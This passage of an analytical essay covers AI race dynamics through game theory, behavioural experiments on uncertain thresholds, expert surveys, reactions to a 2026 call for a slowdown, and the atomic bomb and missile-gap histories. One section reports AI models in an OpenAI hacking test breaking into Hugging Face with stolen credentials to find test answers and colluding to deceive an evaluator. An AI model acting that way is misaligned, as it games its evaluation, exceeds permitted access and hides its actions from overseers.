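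With the numbers above, their equations give a 62 percent chance that neither country arms, compared with zero if the two don't talk. If a country gained only 0.1 by arming when its rival did not, the chance would be about 85 percent. A reluctant country will still sometimes trust a rival that then arms. No form of talk can prevent this, because a country determined to arm has no reason to admit it. It is also always possible that each country ignores what the other says, in which case both arm.

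Baliga and Sjöström see similar behavior in history. In 1912 Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year to avoid an arms race between Britain and Germany, but Germany took a tough line and the race went on. In 1935 Hitler signed an agreement that limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one, without intending to keep it. In the nuclear test ban of 1963, both sides may have meant what they said. These cases show that each behavior occurs, but not how common it is.

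Talk does not change the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma. In the example with one unworried country, Country 2 should ignore friendly words from Country 1 because it knows that Country 1 does better by racing. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown in September 2026, their words alone could not show whether they were sincere, since sincere and insincere countries both sound friendly in the model. Such calls could still make restraint more likely if most AI companies believed that few others were determined to race.

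### When one optimist is enough

Even when actors trust one another, the most optimistic one can make the decision for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five actors judge a harmful project independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of going ahead by mistake. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. To bring the group's risk down to 10 percent, each actor's chance would have to fall to about 2 percent.

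The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder with the most optimistic estimate wins and tends to pay too much. If people's errors are independent, a larger group makes the average of their estimates more accurate but the highest estimate less accurate. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, expected little harm and had a few released for hunting. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

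A careful bidder allows for the winner's curse by bidding less. Similarly, an actor about to go ahead can ask why nobody else has. Bostrom and colleagues work out how cautious it should be in an example where the true values of projects and the errors in judging them both have a standard deviation of 1. An actor deciding alone should go ahead if its estimate is above 0. With two such actors, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. A majority vote would also remove most of the problem.

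AI firms would find either remedy hard to use. A firm that is first to reach a capability cannot learn much from its rivals' inaction, because they may be unable to build it yet. A vote among the firms able to build it would also be skewed toward building it, because people who think nobody should build AGI seldom run companies that are close to doing so. Bostrom and colleagues make the general point that people who thought a project was a bad idea may have stopped working toward it, so those still able to carry it out are more optimistic than average.

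The 41 percent would fall to 10 percent if all five actors made the same mistake together. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, raises the more practical objection that institutions often catch individual mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials will check for them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Armstrong thought all three conditions applied to future AI, but not to the AI of 2016.

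Another doubt is whether acting alone has done more harm than good. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much progress seems to have come from people who defied their contemporaries, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most officials with access to them presumably opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too obedient, so that some recklessness was a useful correction. Neither answer settles whether acting alone has done more good than harm. But a good average record is not very reassuring about a technology that might cause irreversible harm, because later successes could not make up for that.

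The curse can also start a race. Suppose the 36 percent limit from the two-country game applied in a larger group. A worried country with five rivals, each independently 10 percent likely to race, would face a 41 percent chance that at least one of them did. Because that is above the limit, the country would race too, even though it thought each rival very likely to hold back.

### Not knowing where the danger begins

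Countries may agree that a catastrophe is possible but be unsure how bad it would be, or how far they can go before it happens. In the RAND game, uncertainty about severity makes no difference if countries care only about the average outcome. A country that thinks the harm is equally likely to be 0 or 50 acts like one that is sure it is 25. Uncertainty about where the danger begins can be much more damaging.

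Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested both kinds of uncertainty on 400 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than a certain number of chips, the danger line, each member lost €15. Each student also received €20 that they could not spend on chips, so nobody could lose money overall. The researchers did not mention climate change to the students, so the results may apply to other shared dangers.

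Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding. Ten groups played under each of four conditions:

| Danger line | Loss for each player | Groups that avoided disaster | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 chips | between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| between 100 and 200 chips | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
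| between 100 and 200 chips | between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Cooperation collapsed when the students did not know where the line for disaster was, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. In 16 of the 20 groups that did not know the line, the students bought so few chips that disaster was certain. The other four groups still had at least an 80 percent chance of disaster, and it struck all of them.

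The students' incentives explain the difference. If the line is known to be 150 and the group is one chip short, the last chip costs its buyer €1 and saves them €15. If the line could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, or 20 cents including the 5 cents the buyer gets back from any chip. The chip is worth €2 to the group, but nobody wants to pay €1 for 20 cents, so uncertainty about the line turns a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

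Uncertainty about the line also made the students less likely to keep their pledges. When they knew the line, 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When only the line was uncertain, they proposed a higher target, 166 chips on average, but 82 percent bought fewer than they had pledged. This fits the finding that talk helps in a coordination game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Even when the line was known, a single student's broken pledge caused each of the two failures.

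In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how precisely people must know the threshold for disaster by varying the range within which it could lie. In theory, a student who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €1 but loses the 5 cents the chip would have returned, for a net gain of 95 cents. The student's expected loss from disaster rises by €15 divided by the width of the range. Cooperation should therefore be stable only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips.

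| Range of the danger line | Groups that avoided disaster | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 for certain, the other 6 with at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results for the known line and the widest range match those of 2012 and may come from the same groups, so the new evidence is in the three middle rows, and it fits the theory well. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 made students more honest but saved no groups, while narrowing it from 20 to 10 saved several.

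A more recent experiment found a milder effect when people could respond to one another over time. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave 240 people in Australia $40 each and had them play in groups of six for ten rounds. If a group's total contributions fell short of a threshold, each member lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a warning that narrowed the range.

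| What the group knew | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|
| the line is $120 | 90% |
| the line is between $0 and $240 | 30% |
| a warning narrowed the range to $84–156 | 40% |
| a warning narrowed the range to $108–132 | 70% |

With only ten groups in each row, the difference between 30 and 70 percent could be due to chance. Even after the narrower warning, only two of the ten groups gave the $132 that would have made them completely safe. Groups that never received a warning still gave $101 on average, so they still cooperated, though less. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people contribute more when they fear an uncertain line than when there is no line.

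Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it. A firm may believe that some future system will reach that point and still think that its next model probably will not. The firm keeps the profit from that model but shares the added risk with everyone else. Rivals could therefore keep racing to build more capable systems even if they agree that doing so will eventually lead to catastrophe.

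In some ways the problem is harder for AI than in these experiments. The students could make up for one member's small contribution, but one reckless AI developer might cross the line however careful the others were. Unlike competing AI developers, the students also gained nothing from outdoing one another. Fear of crossing an uncertain line is a weak deterrent, so Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties that countries impose themselves, such as trade restrictions on those that stay out of an agreement.

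### What rivals know about each other's progress

Rivals may also be unsure how capable each other's AI is. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager among research on how changing what rivals know can promote cooperation. Another variation on the RAND game shows that more information does not always promote cooperation.

Suppose two countries are equally likely to be level or far apart in AI development, and each values coming first at 80. If they are level, racing while the other holds back raises a country's chance of coming first by 50 percentage points, a gain of 40. If they are far apart, it raises that chance by only 5 points, a gain of 4. If they don't know the gap, they go by the average gain of 22. If they count the danger of catastrophe as a loss of 25, joint restraint is stable while they are uncertain, but both will race if they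 learn that they are level. If they count it as a loss of 15, both race while they are uncertain, and learning that they are far apart would make joint restraint possible. Whether revealing the gap helps therefore depends on how much the countries fear a catastrophe.

Knowing whether a rival is still holding back is more clearly useful. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time and face a shared risk of disaster that grows as AI gets further ahead of safety work. In one version, a firm sees what its rival has built only after a delay, much as AI companies today have unreleased internal models. A longer delay makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

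The repeated RAND game gives an idea of how long countries can take to detect cheating and still deter it. Suppose the harm from a catastrophe is set at 10, there are no interim profits, and the countries rely on a grim trigger, the threat that they will all race permanently if they detect cheating. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a country gains from cheating only if it can hide it for at least ten rounds. If the chance is 30 percent, three rounds are enough.

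## Why the disagreement lasts and warnings are distrusted

Two rivals could watch each other's AI projects closely and still disagree about how dangerous the work is. AI experts disagree too, even though they read the same papers and test the same models. The most prominent warnings also come from people who may benefit from them.

### Where experts part ways

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Their answers formed two clusters. People in one saw future AI as a tool that its owners can control, while people in the other saw it as an agent that may pursue its own goals. Each group's average answers are shown below on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

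| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

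At least a fifth of respondents must have thought both that researchers should be concerned and that people overstate the risks. The safety researchers were also the most confident that existing methods could produce AGI, so part of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do.

Many respondents barely knew the arguments for worrying about AI. About 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would also seek things like its own survival, or had only heard of it. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than people), 15 percent thought we could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

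Field suspects that skepticism comes partly from unfamiliarity with safety research, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to read it. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, three of them warnings about powerful technology, and opinions hardly changed. A short excerpt is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that skeptics only need to hear the arguments.

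Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied. About ten of those who replied were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship program that funded the survey, so their answers are weak evidence about safety researchers in general.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the exact points where opposing arguments diverge. They used several AI models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk from 2018 to March 2026. They then compared 9,182 pairs of conclusions about existential risk, one optimistic and one pessimistic in each pair, and found that 82 percent of the pairs were contradictory. They used the models to trace these contradictions to root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

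| Kind of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers make such claims |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: what leads to what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast: what will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual: what is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative: what is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The rest concerned definitions. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence in the long run, are a typical pair. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many good AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that rewrite themselves, and says there is no second chance after an existential failure.

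The podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, and AI models had to infer many premises that speakers left unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no objection to 196. Koçak and colleagues also cite an earlier project in which opposing experts talked for months. That project also traced the dispute to forecasts and causes, but the experts' views hardly converged.

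### Facts, evidence and values

Time can settle a dispute over what AI will be able to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30 percent. A proof that others can check would settle the question. There is no such convenient test for a forecast that people will lose control of AI, because those who are right may find out too late to prevent it.

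Experts also disagree about what counts as evidence. Field cites the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes an engineering approach, which starts from the failures of existing systems, from a philosophical one, which reasons about very advanced systems that nobody has built. People who take the philosophical approach count a thought experiment about superintelligence as evidence, while those who take the engineering approach consider it speculation. One of Field's respondents complained that a warning simply extended a line on a graph, and another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization". More arguments of the same kind would probably not have persuaded either of them.

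Disagreement about values is easy to miss. LeCun and Yampolskiy both find extinction unacceptable, but they may differ on how large a chance of it they would accept in return for, say, cures for most diseases. Two people could agree that the chance was 5 percent and still disagree about whether to go ahead. When researchers were asked in 2023 about the chance of extinction or a similar loss of human power, their median answer was 5 percent but the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so the more worried half must have averaged at least 27 percent. Before the public event, which was held at Harvard, the median answer among attendees was around 50 percent, largely because worried people are more likely to attend such events.

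Even the word "catastrophe" can mislead. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. They counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, so someone could expect a catastrophe of that size and still think extinction practically impossible.

### The evidence dilemma

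Governments face what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma", because AI changes quickly but evidence about its dangers comes slowly. A government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work or even do harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel.

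Suppose a precaution costs 10, and AI will cause a loss of 100 if it is dangerous and nobody acts in time. A government that puts the chance of danger at 20 percent can pay 10 now. If it waits and learns in time whether AI is dangerous, it expects to pay 2, because there is a 20 percent chance it will need the precaution. If it learns too late, it expects to lose 20. Acting now is better if the chance of learning too late is above about 44 percent.

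A government that puts the danger at 50 percent should act once that chance passes 11 percent, and one that puts it at 10 percent should always wait. So people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about how much evidence to wait for. If the early precaution had only an even chance of working, the government that sees a 20 percent danger would never do better by acting now.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why proof may come late. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Developers keep much of what they know about training and safety problems to themselves, and the systems they use internally are more capable than those outsiders can study. Training a leading model also costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent scientists cannot simply repeat the work.

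### Why a rival's warning is weak evidence

The people with the best information about AI are often those with the most money at stake. When the head of an AI company warns of danger, the warning may be sincere. It may also be meant to protect the company's lead by slowing everyone else, or to attract investors by suggesting that its product is immensely powerful. The same person can have more than one of these motives.

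How much a warning should change someone's mind depends on how likely the warning would be if there were no danger. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI is very dangerous, and that a company would warn of it 80 percent of the time if it was and 60 percent of the time if it wasn't. Hearing the company's warning should raise the listener's estimate only to 25 percent. A warning from someone with nothing to gain should raise the estimate to 67 percent, if that person would warn 80 percent of the time if AI was very dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it wasn't. A listener who thinks the company would say the same thing either way learns nothing about the danger from its warning.

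Such warnings are also easy to make, and company leaders have made them for years while building the technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

A warning is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker gives something up. In September 2026 Altman put off OpenAI's share sale, according to Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*. That is a real sacrifice, though a company can have several reasons to postpone a share sale. The same month a senior researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that many people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His resignation is fairly convincing evidence that he is sincere, but much weaker evidence that the people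 he describes are right.

### How people received the 2026 call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported it, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Trump denuncia suposta 'conspiração doentia' contra a inteligência artificial*. Their support is harder to explain as an attempt to protect Anthropic's lead, since they compete with Anthropic. But companies that are behind may welcome a pause if the leader is pulling away, and all of them might like rules that keep out newcomers.

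Dave Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he objects that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public. He says Amodei was not worried enough to delay the public offering. He adds that readers who already trusted Amodei would find the essay responsible, while those who thought him a huckster would see it as more hucksterism. In terms of the example above, these readers disagree about how likely the warning would be if there were no danger, so the essay raises the trusting readers' estimate of the danger a lot and the skeptics' hardly at all. Karpf does not believe that Altman is sincere, although Altman, unlike Amodei, postponed a share sale.

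Senator Bernie Sanders accepted the warning. He called the executives' agreement a start but said that people racing toward a cliff should hit the brakes, according to The National's *Trump says only AI regulation needed is 'high IQ' president* (2026).

President Trump called the danger from AI a hoax and asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). He also said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China.

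The American president thought opposition to AI helped China, but Chinese state media thought the proposed slowdown was a way to contain China. Amodei had also asked the United States to keep restricting chip sales to China and warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called this kind of talk fearmongering, and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei made the Chinese reading easy by asking for restraint and for an American lead in the same essay.

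China's leaders also see danger in AI. Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026 and said in July that countries must work together to keep AI under human control, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. On the same weekend that Global Times attacked Amodei, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for faster work on managing AI's risks. In a paper that CBS News saw, Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, warned that the danger of human extinction was growing by the day.

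China's rejection of a slowdown therefore doesn't show that its leaders see no danger. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told CBS News that Beijing views the idea as an American attempt to assert dominance. She also doubts that the US government thinks AI is safe, and says its main concern about China is competition. A worried government can still refuse to slow down, as the worried countries in the earlier games did when they expected their rival to race. Xi's public warnings are also only weak evidence of what he would give up, because they might be meant partly to win support abroad for China's own proposals on AI governance.

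### Warnings can advertise the prize

A warning that AI could soon be dangerous usually implies that it could soon be powerful. Amodei predicted that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. A reader who worries about safety will see that as a reason to slow down, but a general may see it as a reason to get such a swarm first.

The RAND game shows how this can defeat a warning's purpose. In that game, increasing the harm of a catastrophe from 10 to 25 made joint restraint possible. Suppose a warning increases the harm both countries expect by that much, but also convinces them that coming first is worth 200 instead of 100. Before counting the catastrophe, each country then gains 36 from racing instead of 16, so both race again. The warning helps only if both countries still value coming first at less than 145.

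Some of the replies to Amodei fit this pattern. Trump dismissed the danger but agreed that AI was a prize worth winning, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Senator Ted Cruz imagined the danger and still wanted to go ahead, saying he would rather have American killer robots than Chinese ones. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that hurried safety laws would make the United States lose the race to China. All three probably believed in the prize before September, though, so their replies do not show that the warning made them keener to win it.

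OpenAI, started in 2015 by founders who feared Google, is a clearer case of fear leading to competition. Companies can hardly avoid the problem by staying silent. Days before Amodei's essay, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models that described a group in northern Yemen working on three missile projects. Governments need to know about such cases, but other armed groups can also learn from the report that the models may be worth trying.

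### Would an accident settle the matter?

People who have given up on arguments sometimes expect an accident to persuade others instead. The incidents of 2026 were a modest test of this. While OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several of its models, including one it had not yet released, the models got out onto the internet. They used stolen or compromised credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently to look for the answers to their test. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* dates the incident to July.

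A 40-member United Nations scientific panel examined the case and found that the models had worked together over several days to deceive an evaluator and hide what they had done, according to ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026). The panel called the conduct malicious because the models had identified the actions as unauthorized in their written reasoning. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that the three conditions for a loss of control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

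OpenAI had given the models a hacking test with deliberately weak guardrails, and they cheated on it. Someone who sees AI as a tool can instead call this bad containment that better engineering would fix, while someone who sees it as an agent will be more struck by the concealment. The concealment is harder to explain away, but the episode ended without a lasting loss of control. Bengio and colleagues had written in February that current systems could not yet escape control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. The UN panel uses a lower bar, based on whether people can reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. By that standard the breach is serious evidence, even though people eventually stopped it.

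Skeptics can question Bengio's impartiality too, since he also chairs the international report. He has much less to gain commercially than Amodei, but he was worried before the evidence came in. In 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 percent.

Two months after the breach, Trump called the danger a hoax. Other governments took such incidents more seriously. Australia's prime minister announced in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government agency in June, and more than 20 countries signed a letter saying AI must remain under human control, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*. The United States and China set up a channel for reporting AI incidents in September but did not agree to a slowdown.

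A worse accident might change more minds, but it could still leave the main question open, because LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether people can recover from the worst failures. People would have recovered from any accident they were still around to study, so LeCun could cite it as evidence for his view. Yampolskiy could answer that the next system will be more capable.

### Would faster progress end the uncertainty?

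If disagreement lasts because nobody knows what AI will be able to do, one answer is to find out sooner, and Sarah Kreps, writing in Kreps and colleagues, favors a faster race for that reason. She compares the uncertain period before AGI with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles because progress lies in data, code and private computing clusters.

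Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate a blockade or sanctions, and rivals whose systems gave similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other. She admits that such systems could be wrong and that leaders might trust them too much.

Her argument depends on speed, but she also assumes that governments and rival companies can follow progress through published test results and estimates of computing power. She concedes that openness creates its own prisoner's dilemma, since a country that opens up while its rival stays secret may lose out.

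Miles Brundage, who thinks speed itself causes the harm, points out that outside testers now typically get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for months. Better testing methods explain part of the change, but he thinks that if they explained all of it, companies would also be fixing more known problems before release, and he sees no sign of that. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems escalate a conflict before anyone can step in. Cold War rivals had years to develop the ideas and habits that kept the peace, while the balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

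Suppose the uncertain period carries a 3 percent risk of a major crisis each year. The chance of a crisis is then 46 percent over 20 years but only 14 percent over five, which illustrates Kreps's point that a shorter period carries less total risk. But if hurrying raised the yearly risk above about 11.5 percent, the five-year period would be more dangerous than the 20-year one, even before counting any harm from a badly tested AGI at the end of it. Kreps and Brundage differ mainly about how much speed raises the yearly risk.

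They also expected different timetables. Kreps put AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps's estimate looks long given AI's progress in 2026. If Brundage's prediction is closer to correct, the period of ambiguity will be short, and going faster would shorten it only a little.

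So far, fast progress has not brought the openness Kreps wants. Developers still keep their most capable systems and much of their safety evidence private, and competition gives them a reason to. Publishing test results and computing use would reduce the ambiguity however fast progress is, so her best argument supports openness rather than faster progress.

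## What happened with earlier technologies

Earlier technologies are a rough test of Kreps's hope that rivals will behave better once they know more. In the five cases below, people acted on a capability before anyone had it, or before they knew how much of it a rival had. Each case covers what people expected, who acted, what they agreed about the danger, what the facts turned out to be, and whether anyone changed course after learning them.

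### The atomic bomb, 1939–1945

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits sets off others. He saw that it might power industry, but also that it might make a bomb thousands of times as strong as any other. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, this did little to impress the leading physicists in Britain, who thought the chain reaction unworkable and suspected Szilard of wanting money from his patent. Szilard had expected this reaction, writing that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

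In December 1938, chemists in Germany split uranium. This made a chain reaction possible if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep research on chain reactions secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" They had the same evidence and both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it.

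By March 1939 the physicists at Columbia had found the neutrons, and so had a team in Paris under Frédéric Joliot. Fermi gave way to his colleagues and asked a journal to hold back the Columbia papers. Szilard's friends then cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to the journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that they could do no harm. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. This removed much of the penalty for keeping quiet. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed to the plan. Niels Bohr also agreed, though he doubted that either a bomb or secrecy would work.

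The French refused to join the secrecy pact. They were as alarmed by Hitler as Szilard was, but they thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. They were right about the kind of bomb they had in mind, which needed tons of ordinary uranium. Nuclear power seemed much closer, and they needed to be first with discoveries to get money for it. They also could not believe that everyone would keep the pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Fermi had written to Joliot two days after Szilard's first letter without mentioning secrecy.

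Their doubt was reasonable given what they knew. If ten laboratories were each 90 percent likely to keep silent, the chance that all ten would was only 35 percent. But the French wrongly thought physicists everywhere were working on the question. Weart found that only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. According to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, self-censorship largely collapsed when Joliot refused. In April 1939, after the French results appeared, physicists in Germany wrote to their own government about uranium explosives.

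Physicists did begin to withhold their results about a year later, and the delay did less harm than Szilard feared. In the spring of 1940, scientists in America and Britain worked out that carbon could slow neutrons enough to keep a reactor's chain reaction going, that a reactor could make plutonium, and that enough of the rare form of uranium could be separated to make a bomb. They published none of this, and the last two discoveries led directly to the bombs of 1945. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from Western journals, took this as a sign that the Americans must be building a bomb, and warned Stalin.

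Szilard, meanwhile, had shifted from urging secrecy to urging faster research. Fearing a German bomb, he drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed and that reached President Roosevelt in October 1939, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Szilard had tried harder than anyone to stop publication, but when research money was slow to arrive, he drafted another letter for Einstein, warning that without funds Szilard would publish a paper on how to make a chain reaction work. The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* reports that he and Fermi soon got their money.

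The fear of a German atomic bomb was mistaken, though nobody in America could have known that in 1939. The German army concluded in 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time for the war. In November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos the next month, but almost everyone else stayed.

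By then the project had other reasons to continue. The United States was still fighting Japan and had already built enormous factories to make the bomb's materials. In May 1945 Szilard and the chemist Harold Urey took their worries to James Byrnes, who would soon be secretary of state, and came away frustrated. According to Szilard's later account, the only one we have, Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage, and asked how Congress could be expected to fund more atomic research without seeing results from what it had already spent. Competition with a new rival and the need to justify past spending are also familiar motives in the AI race.

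### The missile gap, 1957–1961

The missile gap was a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent in about half an hour. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have enough missiles to destroy US bombers on the ground. They agreed that the missiles were dangerous but disagreed about how many there were.

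| Date of US estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | could reach 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| mid-1961 | 50–100 missiles |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| early 1960s, looking back | 4 launchers of the first type, besides those at the test range |
| mid-1964 | 205–235 launchers |

The early figures were forecasts of how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, and the Soviet Union built fewer. Analysts had little other evidence, so their estimates depended heavily on what they assumed. In a June 1961 estimate (CIA, 1961), analysts could not confirm a single ICBM base apart from the test range, yet they believed on "reasonably good evidence" that at least two to four existed. Army and Navy intelligence thought that evidence tenuous. The dispute within the intelligence agencies had begun in late 1959, according to a CIA (1975) history, and since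 then the Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles built in reply, had argued for higher numbers. British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence and came closer on ICBMs, though they did poorly on shorter-range missiles.

The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concedes that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it. It attributes the crisis to how much Soviet rockets and spaceflight impressed everyone from analysts to the public. The agency was defending its own record, but this explanation is plausible, because a satellite that anyone could hear on the radio was much more vivid evidence than photographs that showed no missile bases.

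Satellite photographs and other new information settled the question in the summer of 1961. The US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* reproduces the September estimate, which describes a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, even that was too high. In a later estimate from the same series, the first type of Soviet ICBM had only four launchers, all at one site.

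The United States did not scale back its missile plans when the gap disappeared. In March 1961 President Kennedy had asked Congress for ten more missile submarines and for twice the capacity to produce Minuteman, a new ICBM. The first Minutemen entered service in October 1962, when the gap had been gone for more than a year. By 1967 the country had 1,000 Minutemen, 54 larger Titan missiles, and 41 submarines that could carry another 656 missiles.

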